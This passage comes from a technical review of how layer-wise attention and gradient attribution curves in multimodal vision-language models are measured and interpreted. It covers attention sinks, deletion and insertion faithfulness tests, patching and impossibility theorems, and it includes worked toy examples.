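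One of their tests, which is relevant to depth curves, compared gradients of each layer's own logit, read with the logit lens, with gradients of the final logit. Using each layer's own logit raised the overlap between map and object from 33.1% to 36.3% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 26.9% to 32.5% in Florence-2, but only from 22.9% to 23.6% in PaliGemma. The size of the difference varies by model, but the two targets evidently highlight different visual tokens, so a curve computed with one can't substitute for a curve computed with the other.

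Shen provides indirect evidence about layer depth in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. His maps weight each layer by the measured size of its gradients and by a built-in preference for deep layers. He compared them with maps of where people looked when answering the same questions. The score is the map's average value at the places people attended to most, in standard deviations above the map's mean. The full method scored 1.014. It scored 0.918 without the measured gradient sizes and −0.210 without the preference for deep layers, which is worse than an arbitrary map would score on average.

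The layer weighting that makes the maps resemble human attention comes almost entirely from an assumption. At the best setting, a layer receives about 55 times the weight of one 20 layers below it. Shen found something similar with the propagation method of Chefer and colleagues, which scored −0.205 over all layers and 0.591 over the last 12 alone. He attributes both results to noise in the early layers.

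That may be right, but resemblance to human attention is a poor test of when a model uses a picture. A layer that gathered information about the whole scene would score badly even if the answer depended on it. Shen also takes the order in which one answer mentions foreground and background food as clear evidence of "the model's internal stages of visual reasoning", but the order of words in a single answer has no bearing on the order of layers.

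### A crossing that the set-up guarantees

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) computes a score for each layer by attribution patching, with one group for the image and another for the text after it. Its target is not the answer but the strength of an internal feature, a pattern of activation that the study picks out for analysis. The corrupted input replaces the visual tokens with an average taken over 256 other picture-question pairs. To first order, the effect of replacing the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

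$$\Delta_t^{\ell} \approx \big(\tilde h_t^{\ell} - h_t^{\ell}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_t^{\ell}}$$

where $F$ is the target, $h$ comes from the original run and $\tilde h$ from the corrupted one. The study evaluates the gradient at one of the two runs and averages the scores over the 100 samples that activate the feature most strongly.

This score must be interpreted differently from an attention gradient because it covers everything a position holds after a layer, rather than what one layer's attention moves. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the visual tokens, so every text position scores zero. If the target is the answer, only the answer position can score above zero after the last layer, because no more information can move between positions. In any model that uses the picture, scores above zero must therefore appear first at the visual tokens and later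 at text positions.

With this kind of score, only the depth at which the image and text curves cross is informative. It gives a rough estimate of where the relevant image information has reached the text positions. An early image peak and a late text peak are not evidence of stages.

### The object and the rest of the picture

PixelRefer comes closest to separating an object from its visual context. It adds object tokens for a region that the user points to, separate from the global image tokens that represent the whole picture. In the early layers, the two groups attend to each other across the whole picture, and attention later narrows towards the object tokens.

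The answer tokens favour the object over the context at every layer, so there is no layer where the object overtakes the context. Their attention to the global image tokens is sparse and often falls in strips. Narrowing attention is compatible with a model that first gathers scene information and then uses it to interpret the object, but also with one that identifies the object from the start and attends less and less to everything else.

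The dedicated tokens may bias the results towards the object, because a region given as a compact summary is easier to attend to than the same region spread over dozens of patches. Models without such tokens could behave differently.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *VIGOR*, examine the depth at which attention from a word to ordinary visual tokens best matches the region the word describes. Their benchmark has 1,000 pictures with 31,433 masks, three-quarters of them for objects and their parts. They gave 26 models from the InternVL, Qwen-VL, Gemma and Ministral families the same caption for each picture and recorded the attention from each concept word to the visual tokens. They used average precision to measure how well this attention ranks pixels inside the mask above those outside it.

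Averaged over all models, the match is poor in early layers, improves through the middle ones, peaks at middle-to-late depth and drops sharply near the end. Even the peak is a rather loose match. The best model's overall precision is only 31.2%, compared with 5.8% for random maps, and the most-attended point falls inside the right region at most 38.7% of the time in any model.

The benchmark also contains scene concepts, such as actions and spatial relations, which are closer to visual context than objects are. Attention reaches a highest precision of 36.9% for objects, about seven times the 5.0% scored by random maps. For scene concepts, its highest precision is 34.2%, about twice the random score of 17.7%, which is higher because scene concepts have large masks. Chen and colleagues do not give separate depth curves for objects and scenes, so the result doesn't show whether models attend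 to scenes earlier.

The benchmark is also partly circular. Where no mask existed, the annotation system generated candidates with several tools, including the attention maps of multimodal models, and it relied more on attention-based candidates for colours and edges. High alignment on those concepts may therefore partly reflect similarity between different models' attention. But these concepts account for only about 6% of the masks, so they probably contribute little to the overall peak.

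### The picture and the text

The most familiar layer-by-layer curves compare attention to the picture with attention to the words of the question. *Seeing but Not Believing* plots relative attention per token in its main figure. Attention per token is higher for the text at every layer, and only the gap changes. The picture seems to overtake the text partway through the model because the two curves use different vertical scales. Since a picture usually has many more tokens than a question, its total attention could still be larger, so the figure doesn't identify a layer where the model switches from one to the other.

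*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaked in the intermediate layers of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, both with 36 layers, as they wrote out their reasoning. For each generated token and layer, the study took the strongest attention to visual tokens in any head and averaged this over samples. The averages were much lower in early and late layers, for both models and on all the benchmarks. They also declined as the reasoning went on, so the height of a layer curve depends on which generated token it describes.

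Measuring only the strongest head at each layer could explain some of the disagreement with *Seeing but Not Believing*. If a few heads in the middle layers attend to the picture very strongly and many heads in later layers attend to it moderately, the maximum would peak in the middle layers while the average kept rising.

The most ambitious account comes from Ye, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *The Ebb and Flow of Multimodal Focus*. They examined ten Qwen-VL, InternVL and LLaVA checkpoints on 2,000 picture-question pairs, and describe three phases: an early one in which the answer attends to the question, a middle one in which visual tokens attend to one another, and a late return to the question. Their two curves are the average attention from answer tokens to question tokens, and the average among visual tokens:

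$$M_{A \to Q}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y}\sum_{j \in Q} A_{ij}^{\ell}, \qquad M_{I \to I}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V}\sum_{j \in V} A_{ij}^{\ell}$$

Here $Y$, $Q$ and $V$ are the answer, question and visual tokens. Ye and colleagues rescale the curves to run from 0 to 1, subtract the first from the second, and define a "Visual Relay Window" around the layer where the difference is largest.

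The phases do occur in the same order in ten checkpoints, but the method helps produce this regularity. The paper uses this pair of curves because they moved in opposite directions more clearly than any other pair, with a correlation of −0.93. It also looks for the peak only between 20% and 80% of the model's depth, so the window could not have been centred on the first or last few layers. And if each curve is rescaled by its own minimum and maximum, a change from 0.90 to 0.92 looks as large as one from 0.1 to 0.9.

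One advantage of the chosen curves is that they come from different rows of the attention matrix, so the softmax doesn't make one fall when the other rises. Attention from the answer to the question and from the answer to the picture would compete, because those weights come from the same rows.

There is a less obvious problem with the visual curve. When the picture precedes the question, a causal mask lets visual tokens attend only to each other and to whatever text opens the prompt. It follows that

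$$M_{I \to I}^{\ell} = 1 - (\text{average attention from visual tokens to the opening text})$$

A rise in what Ye and colleagues call visual consolidation is the same as a fall in attention to the opening text. They assign every token to the picture, the question or the answer, which presumably places the opening text with the question. If so, a general shift of attention towards the opening tokens at some depth would raise one curve and lower the other, even if the model's processing of the picture and the question did not change. Separating the opening text from the question would show how much of the pattern remains.

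### Tokens that attract attention without carrying content

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention despite containing little information relevant to the answer. A common explanation is that softmax makes each head distribute all of its attention, even when no token is relevant. In that case, models often learn to put the attention on the first token.

*Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (2024) measures norm-based attention, which accounts for both a token's attention weight and the size of the vector it passes on. At every layer, the last text token's norm-based attention was far higher to the first five tokens than to the others, and the gap widened from the middle layers onwards. The pattern was almost identical for 50 randomly selected pictures.

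The opening of a prompt is usually the same for every picture and question. Under a causal mask, its vectors are then also the same, so attending to them can't add information about an object in the picture, such as a sphere. But the more attention they receive, the less is left for all other tokens, and this can reverse the apparent trend in attention to the picture across layers.

| Attention from the answer position (invented numbers) | Layer 5 | Layer 20 |
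|---|---|---|
| Opening tokens | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Picture | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Question | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Picture's share with the opening tokens left out | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Attention to the image halves between the two layers, while the image's share of the attention outside the sink (the beginning-of-sequence token) doubles. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* sets attention to this token to zero before averaging. This removes the token from the map, but the other tokens' shares change only if the researcher then rescales the rows.

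Attention sinks can also distort gradient-weighted attention. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a sink with a gradient of 0.2, and 0.1 to a visual token with a gradient of 0.5. The weighted scores are 0.18 and 0.05, so the sink seems to matter more. But the gradient before the softmax is −0.027 for the sink and +0.027 for the visual token, because moving attention from the sink to the visual token would help the answer. High scores for the system prompt, such as those in *Not All Tokens*, could therefore come from sinks, and plotting the pre-softmax gradients across layers would be one way to check.

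Some visual tokens seem to attract attention largely regardless of the prompt. *Token Sequence Compression for Efficient Multimodal Computing* (2025) ranked visual tokens by attention and found that changing the prompt hardly changed the ranking. The top-ranked regions often did not match the informative parts of the image, and the rankings did not stabilize across layers.

*VisiPruner* (2025) also finds that the most-attended visual tokens in shallow layers stay the same whatever the instruction. To test whether these tokens still summarise the whole picture, the study masked the top 10% of them in the first two layers, and performance on general benchmarks did not suffer. At least in those layers, a peak in attention to the picture is very weak evidence that the attended tokens affect the answer.

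### Which peaks replicate

The studies differ so much in what they measure that a shared peak is easier to find than a shared order.

| Source | Models | Quantity | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Visual Token Retention* | Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B | Strongest attention from reasoning tokens to the picture | Highest in intermediate layers |
| Ye and colleagues | Ten Qwen-VL, InternVL and LLaVA checkpoints | Attention within the picture minus attention from answer to question | Highest in the middle, where the search was confined |
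| Chen and colleagues | 26 InternVL, Qwen-VL, Gemma and Ministral models | Match between a word's attention and the region it describes | Peaks at middle-to-late depth, averaged over models |
| *Seeing but Not Believing* | Several model families | Attention per token | Picture gains on text with depth but stays below it |
| PixelRefer | A model with dedicated object tokens | Attention from the answer to object and global image tokens | Object ahead at every depth |

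The middle peak is fairly robust. It appears in Qwen3-VL both in attention from the reasoning to the picture and in attention within the picture, and the within-picture curve has a similar shape in InternVL and LLaVA. *Interpreting Attention Heads* also finds that heads in middle-to-late layers contribute most to transferring information from picture to text. These studies use different receiving positions and scores, so a single measurement artifact is unlikely to explain all the results.

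The results do not support a claim that one model family uses the picture earlier than another. Ye and colleagues find that the middle phase varies in extent and end point from model to model. Chen and colleagues pool all four families by relative depth, so an average peak at, say, 65% depth could combine models that peak at 50% with others that peak at 80%. This average is the only result for Gemma and Ministral.

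The depth of the peak also depends on the task. In Qwen3-VL-4B, Ye and colleagues found that the middle phase was longer and ended later for questions about fine visual detail than for high-level reasoning questions. A comparison of context and object tokens would therefore have to use the same questions for both groups, because otherwise a difference in depth might reflect harder questions about one group.

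In *Seeing but Not Believing*, attention shifts from the text towards the picture across the layers, whereas in Ye and colleagues' account it returns to the question at the end. Within the picture, *Nüwa* and PixelRefer both describe a progression from broad processing to a focus on the object. If scene context comes first, the order is the reverse of that in the look-up account of the sphere task, where the model finds the object's colour before it searches the accompanying text. The two orders do not conflict, because "context" means the surrounding scene in one and a text in the other, but evidence for one is not evidence about the other. PixelRefer is the only one of these studies that tracks object and context tokens separately, and its object tokens stay ahead of its context tokens in every layer.

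### Whether attention explains the answer

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that they could construct very different weights for the same text that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if many attention patterns yield the same answer, the one the model happens to use can't be the reason for it.

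In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative attention weights separately for each text, which shows little about what a trained model could do. They instead trained whole models to use different attention while making similar predictions. The resulting weights were less useful than the original ones as a fixed guide for a simpler classifier, so the original weights had captured something about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

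Wiegreffe and Pinter's result suggests that attention isn't arbitrary, and Chen and colleagues offer some support for this in multimodal models. Across 16 models, those whose attention more closely matched the right regions tended to score better on hallucination benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.70. But this compares whole models, and better models may simply do both things better. Jain and Wallace's concern applies to any particular peak in a depth curve, which might move or disappear without changing the answer. This could happen in more ways in a decoder with dozens of layers and many heads in each than in a classifier with one attention layer.

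The evidence on whether attention or gradients find objects better is mixed. Chen and colleagues chose attention because it matched their masks better than the logit lens or Grad-CAM, a gradient method. In Bousselham and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5, Grad-CAM overlapped with the objects by 28.9% and attention by 19.1%. However, they averaged attention over all layers, which would have lowered its score if attention is accurate mainly in the middle layers, as Chen and colleagues find.

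A peak in an attention or gradient curve doesn't establish that the model uses the tokens at that depth. An attention weight can be high even if the information it passes on doesn't affect the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* examines cases in which models attend to the relevant evidence and still answer wrongly, and an attention curve alone can't distinguish these from cases in which the evidence decided the answer. Gradients are closer to a test of use because they measure how sensitive the output is to the tokens, but only for very small changes. To support the claim that the model uses the tokens at a given depth, researchers have to alter the computation in those layers and see whether the answer changes.

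Of the attention studies, the one by Ye and colleagues most directly tests whether the middle phase affects how well answers match the picture. They first sampled five answers to each of 200 picture-question pairs from a hallucination benchmark. For answers that the picture did not support, the middle phase was narrower and ended earlier, and the model attended less to the picture afterwards. They then paired supported and unsupported answers to the same prompt. From the first word at which the two differed, they replaced the visual tokens' activations in the unsupported run with those from the supported run. Replacing them in the middle-phase layers turned 41.4% of unsupported answers into supported ones, compared with 8.7% for the layers before and 11.2% for those after. When they shifted this window of layers by one or two layers, keeping its width the same, the average was 27.6%.

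These numbers would be good evidence that the model uses the visual tokens, but it is hard to see what the experiment changed unless the procedure differed from the published description. Under an ordinary causal mask, words generated after the picture can't affect the visual tokens. The paired runs share the same picture and prompt, so their visual tokens should have identical activations, and exchanging them should do nothing. Resampling the rest of the answer could rescue some answers by chance, but this would not explain why the rate depends so much on which layers are exchanged.

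## How far gradient scores agree with what the model uses

An attribution score is faithful if it predicts what happens when someone changes the scored part. But there are many ways to change a part of a model, and a score can predict the effect of one change well and another badly. Gradients describe only very small changes, so a gradient curve may not predict what would happen if the model could not use the object tokens at all.

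### Faithful to which change

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this into their definition. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. For every intervention in the family, the scores must satisfy

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the model's output when someone runs the intervention, and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the scores imply without running it. The definition has a second condition, validity: training must have prepared the model for the kind of altered input that the intervention creates. Madsen and colleagues belong to a company, Guide Labs, that promotes a model designed to meet both conditions, and they argue that methods applied after ordinary training can guarantee neither. The definition is useful even to someone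 who doubts that conclusion.

In the two-token example, whether gradient-weighted attention is faithful depends on the family of deletions. With a tolerance of 0.1, it is faithful to deletions that leave the other token's weight unchanged, but not to those after which the softmax redistributes the freed attention, because its prediction for the context token is then off by 0.168.

### Deletion and insertion

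Most published tests of faithfulness rank the tokens by score and then remove them in that order. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the ranked tokens into 20 groups of about equal size. Its deletion test removes the groups one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures the likelihood of the model's original response after each step. If the ranking is good, the likelihood drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with everything removed and restores the groups in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

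Insertion tests sufficiency and deletion tests necessity. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, call a set of image regions sufficient if the model gives the answer with only those regions visible, and necessary if the model doesn't give the answer without them. If two regions show the same fact, each may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

A random ranking provides a baseline for the two areas. Deleting 30% of the tokens at random leaves the same kind of random set as inserting 70% at random, so the insertion and deletion areas should be equal on average, provided both tests blank out regions in the same way. A ranking contains useful information only to the extent that its insertion area exceeds its deletion area.

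Some gradient maps do rather badly on insertion and deletion tests. Chen, Guo and colleagues tested LLaVA-CAM, which builds heat maps from gradients of token probabilities. On image captions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, its insertion area was 0.498 and its deletion area 0.556, which is worse than a random ranking should do. For LLaVA-1.5 on a question-answering benchmark, the areas were 0.776 and 0.775. iGOS++, another gradient-based method, did better on the Qwen captions, with 0.533 and 0.489. Chen and Guo's own method, EAGLE, reached 0.648 and 0.435, but it searches for regions that raise the answer's probability when kept and lower it when removed, so it directly optimises what the tests measure. None of these methods scores attention weights layer by layer.

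The area under a curve can also hide reversals along it. Chen, Guo and colleagues point out that an answer's probability may first rise and then fall as regions are added. Yuan and colleagues force their curves to move in only one direction, which removes any step that reverses the trend. In the sphere task, deleting "The red object contains item I" might make the correct answer more likely, but a curve processed this way would not show it.

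### Inputs unlike the training data

The standard objection to deletion is that it creates inputs that did not appear in training. Madsen and colleagues note that common replacements, such as zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks, force the model to extrapolate. If the answer changes, the cause may be the loss of a token the model needed or the effect of the replacement itself.

Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) indicate in *Reading Why* how large this side effect can be. In one of their small text models, deleting a word requires rescaling the remaining words. When they applied the rescaling for a typical sentence pair without deleting anything, answer probabilities moved by up to 0.048. A test with random deletions helps because any general disturbance should affect random and top-ranked words alike.

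One solution is to train the model with parts of its input masked, so that inputs with missing tokens resemble its training data. Madsen and colleagues do this, but researchers who study an existing multimodal model can't choose how it was trained. They can instead replace the content with content from another real input. In the sphere task, replacing the green sphere with a red one produces an ordinary picture, whereas replacing it with a grey rectangle does not. This swap tests only whether the answer depends on the sphere's colour. Activation patching applies the same idea inside the model, although combining activations from two runs can still create a state that no real input produces.

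Deleting part of the input can break something unrelated in the model. A gradient avoids this problem because it is computed at the original input, but the change it measures may be too small to represent removal. When the two methods disagree, either result may therefore be misleading.

### Comparisons with actual changes

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared gradient estimates with full interventions in two vision-language-action models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, which take camera pictures and an instruction and produce robot movements. They used samples from 10,000 steps of recorded robot tasks and altered the instructions in several ways, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the instruction. At each layer of the module that generates movements, they used attribution patching to estimate how restoring the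 original attention output would change the prediction error. For some layers, they also restored the output and measured the change.

In GR00T the estimates tracked the measured effects closely, with a correlation of 0.946. In $\pi_{0.5}$ the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero, and the gradient underestimated the effect of most layers. When the altered instruction reversed a direction, the estimates at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative, between roughly −0.05 and −0.35. Excluding the direction changes raised the correlation only to 0.097, although the agreement in rank order improved from 0.097 to 0.251.

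Wulff and Cangelosi attribute the mismatch to non-linearity. A gradient treats everything between a layer and the output as linear, so it misses more non-linearity the further the layer is from the output. This is plausible, but their own results fit it only partly. The estimates are good in GR00T's 32-layer module, so depth alone does not make them inaccurate. One of the sign reversals in $\pi_{0.5}$ occurs as late as layer 14. They also describe the mismatch as most pronounced in early layers, but report that it grows in later ones for changes other than direction. The safest conclusion is that the error in $\pi_{0.5}$ varies from layer to layer, and that nobody could have known this from the gradients alone.

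Tongloy and colleagues ran the closest test of gradient-weighted attention, though on a much smaller scale. They trained two-layer text models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and ranked the words of 1,000 sentence pairs by several methods. Their attention-times-gradient score multiplies attention by the gradient of the answer's probability, keeps the positive part of the product, and sums over both layers and all receiving words. The table gives the results for an ordinary softmax model, averaged over three training runs.

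| Ranking | Answer changes when the top word is deleted | Answer changes when the five lowest words are deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5–6% | 19–20% |
| Gradient times input | 14% | 28.9% |
| Integrated gradients of the probability | 32% | 9.9% |
| Attention | 34% | 5.2% |
| Attention times gradient | 40% | 3.6% |
| Deleting each word in turn | 55% | 0.3% |

Multiplying attention by its gradient ranks words better than using attention alone, and much better than multiplying the input by its gradient, which ranks the least important words worse than chance. The last row shows the best possible result, since its ranking comes from the test itself. In about 45% of pairs, no single deletion changes the answer.

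The ranking of the methods doesn't carry over to other architectures. In a model of the same size that replaces the softmax with squared overlaps, gradient times input found an answer-changing word in 43% of pairs and attention times gradient in 38%. The experiment also can't show whether the attention score ranks layers correctly, because the score is a sum over two layers.

Tongloy and colleagues also compared the rankings with words that people had marked as the reason for the answer. In the softmax model, attention times gradient matched these best, at 55% of its top words. But a rule that ranks the last words of the sentence first matched 58.5%, and deleting its top-ranked word changed only 6 to 8% of answers. A score's agreement with the words people choose may therefore be poor evidence of what the model relied on.

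In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn their scores from interventions instead of computing them from one gradient. At each training step they randomly choose how many components to keep, partly replace the others with their activations from a different input, and adjust the scores to preserve the model's original answer. Because the number varies, the result is a single ordering from most to least needed. A public benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the rest, and measures how much of a logit difference survives, which can exceed the original. The method scores 5.6, the runner-up 1.95, and a random ordering about 0.25.

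The method also beat tuned versions of input times gradient and integrated gradients on that measure. On another measure, which rewards small sets of components that preserve the answer, integrated gradients came close and was sometimes slightly ahead. The weaker gradient methods ranked feed-forward blocks differently from the learned ordering but ranked attention heads largely the same way. The similarity on attention heads is mildly encouraging for attention gradients, although the benchmark uses text-only models and scores a head's whole output rather than its attention to one group of tokens.

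### What a depth-dependent error does to a peak

A score that is wrong by the same factor at every layer still peaks at the right layer, but a factor that changes with depth can move the peak. Let $E^{\ell}$ be the true effect of a token group at layer $\ell$, and let the gradient capture a fraction $r^{\ell}$ of it, so that the score is $S^{\ell} = r^{\ell} E^{\ell}$. If $r^{\ell}$ rises towards the output, the score is still rising at the layer where the true effect peaks, so the measured peak comes too late.

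How far the peak moves depends on how broad it is. Suppose the true effect has a bell shape with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $w$, and $r^{\ell}$ grows exponentially at a rate $a$ per layer. The measured peak is then at

$$\ell_{\text{peak}} = \mu + a w^2$$

Suppose the effects of the object and context tokens both truly peak at layer 14, but the object's effect is concentrated ($w = 4$) and the context's is spread out ($w = 10$). If $a = 0.05$, the gradient captures 2.7 times as large a fraction of the effect at layer 24 as at layer 4. The object's score then peaks at about layer 14.8 and the context's at layer 19. This gap of about four layers is entirely an artefact, although the curves seem to show that the model uses the object before the context.

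The layer where the curves cross is more reliable in this example because both groups have the same error at each layer, and it cancels in their ratio. It would not cancel if the gradient were less accurate for visual tokens than for text. Researchers can address this by running real interventions on both groups at a range of layers and plotting the ratio of estimated to measured effect against depth. This is practical with only two groups, since testing every layer of a 36-layer model takes 72 patched runs per prompt.

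### Image and text on one scale

Attribution errors can also differ between groups of tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that existing attribution methods tend to rank visual tokens below text tokens when they score both together. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but two established methods put no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question made up much of the ranking.

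Their method, VTRACE, corrects for this in two ways. It first subtracts from each token's value vector the average for its modality, which removes the shared component that can distort scores after the softmax. It then rescales the image scores to match the effect of masking. With $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ for the fall in the response's log-probability when the image, the text or both are masked, the image's contribution is

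$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

and the formula for the text swaps $I$ and $T$. This is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint effect between the parts that produce it.

The corrections for bias helped only slightly. In joint rankings of image and text, leaving out the rescaling lowered the insertion area from 0.610 to 0.602 and raised the deletion area from 0.187 to 0.200. Leaving out the indirect routes through intermediate tokens had a larger effect, lowering the insertion area to 0.470 and raising the deletion area to 0.273. Missing routes therefore seem to be a larger problem than bias, at least when a model writes out its reasoning.

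The test may also favour text. Yuan and colleagues remove a word by replacing it with padding, which destroys it, but they remove an image region by blurring it. A blurred green sphere is still green, and the sphere task requires only the sphere's colour from the picture. None of the seven methods they compared was plain gradient-weighted attention, so the size of that method's bias remains unclear. A constant bias would move only the layer where the two curves cross, as would a switch from sums to means.

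### Randomised models

A weaker requirement than faithfulness is that an explanation of a trained model should change when the training is undone. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The parameter test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, either cumulatively from layer to layer or one layer at a time, and compares the heat maps before and after. The data test compares a model trained on real labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Both methods alter the gradients during the backward pass.

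Ordinary gradients depend on the weights by definition. For a linear model $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. A later rerun, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. For integrated gradients on an image classifier, the rank correlation with the original map fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

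Attention gradients would probably pass for the same reason, but passing shows only that they depend on what the model has learned, not that a score at layer 8 describes what layer 8 does. Each layer's gradient includes the effect of all later layers, so randomising only the last layer would alter the score at layer 8 even though nothing up to that layer had changed.

The parameter test is more informative when researchers apply it to the depth curve. If a peak remains in a model with random weights, it must come from the architecture or the scoring method. The built-in preference for deep layers in Shen's maps would remain, as would any shift from image to text positions guaranteed by the set-up of a patching experiment. If a peak disappears, it depends at least partly on training.

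### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring certain facts about a model's behaviour, including how the output responds to changes near the actual input.

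Two functions of one variable illustrate the difficulty. Let $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so with 0 as the baseline, any complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 at $x = 1$ for both functions. But a small increase in $x$ from that point raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

Ordinary gradient-weighted attention falls outside the theorem because it is not complete. In the two-token example its scores add up to 0.219, while switching the head off changes the probability by 0.358. It has the opposite weakness, in that it describes small changes correctly but can be wrong about the effect of removing an input. At $x = 1$ the gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, and multiplying it by $x$ would suggest that removing $x$ raises $g$ by 1, when removing $x$ actually lowers $g$ by 1. The integrated version of attention gradients that Hao and colleagues use is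 complete, and it is also linear if a layer's attention weights are treated as the inputs, so the theorem should apply to it.

The result shows that such methods can fail, but not how often they fail on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then testing the model directly, and note that repeated evaluations can outperform more complex attribution methods. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their learned ordering because the ordering is optimised for a chosen task instead of satisfying fixed axioms. For a claim about stages, the task would be to predict the effect of removing the context or the object at a given depth.

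### Two stages that no question has

Averaging can make even perfectly accurate scores misleading. Suppose a model answers half the questions from the context alone, at layer 8, and the other half from the object alone, at layer 20. This could happen if the sphere task were changed so that half the questions came with a text stating that the sphere contains item P, and the other half asked only for the sphere's colour.

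| | Context score at layer 8 | Object score at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from the context | 1 | 0 |
| Questions answered from the object | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A model that uses both on every question | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average has a context peak followed by an object peak, even though no individual question involves two steps. A model that uses both context and object tokens on every question would have the same average.

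Keeping the scores for each question exposes this. Multiplying the context score at layer 8 by the object score at layer 20 for each question, then averaging the products, gives 0 for the mixture and 0.25 for the model that uses both. With noisy scores, a scatter plot is more useful than a single number, because the mixture forms two clusters near the axes and the other model forms one cluster away from them. Removing each input in turn from every question gives a second check. In the mixture, removing the context changes one half of the answers and removing the object changes the other half.

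Real benchmarks contain mixtures of this kind. MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level picture questions, leaves out questions from its earlier version if text-only models could answer them. MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, is unusually well suited to studying the effect because it presents each problem in six versions, with different amounts of information in the text and the picture. Plotting a separate depth curve for each version would show whether the two peaks ever occur together.

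Where no such versions exist, researchers can sort the questions by how much the answer depends on the picture. Chen, Guo and colleagues add image regions in order of importance and sum how far the answer's probability rises above its lowest value along the way. They prefer this to comparing the full picture with no picture because the probability can rise and then fall back to where it started.

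### When either input is enough

The opposite failure is a curve that shows nothing at all. Let $c$ and $o$ measure how much of the context and the object reaches the answer, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it, and suppose that either is enough:

$$p = 1 - (1-c)(1-o)$$

The derivative with respect to $c$ is $1 - o$, and the derivative with respect to $o$ is $1 - c$, so both are zero when $c = o = 1$. Removing both inputs takes $p$ from 1 to 0, but both depth curves are flat, so a reader would naturally conclude that the model uses neither.

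Removing one input at a time doesn't reveal the problem, because $p$ stays at 1 each time. The gradient scores are faithful to single removals with zero tolerance, but completely wrong about joint removal. This may be true of some of the sentence pairs in which Tongloy and colleagues found no decisive word. Using a logit difference instead of the probability does not help if the redundancy is in the logit itself, for example because a later head can copy the answer from either of two places.

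One can check whether gradient scores agree with what the model uses by removing the context, the object and then both, as Yuan and colleagues do to calibrate their scores. A comparison with two other simple models shows that all three results matter.

| At $c = o = 1$ | Either is enough: $1-(1-c)(1-o)$ | Both are needed: $co$ | Each adds half: $(c+o)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each input | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
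| Fall in $p$ when one is removed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fall in $p$ when both are removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradient for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values show that the inputs matter in the first model, while the plain gradient does not. But they give all three models the same scores, even though only the second resembles look-up in the sphere task, where the answer depends on both the picture and the text.

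The check is harder to do layer by layer. Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of $n$ components that combine non-linearly requires testing every subset, or $2^n$ runs. Two whole token groups need only four runs, but two groups at each of 36 layers make 72 parts and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ subsets. Researchers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, typically blocks of neighbouring layers.

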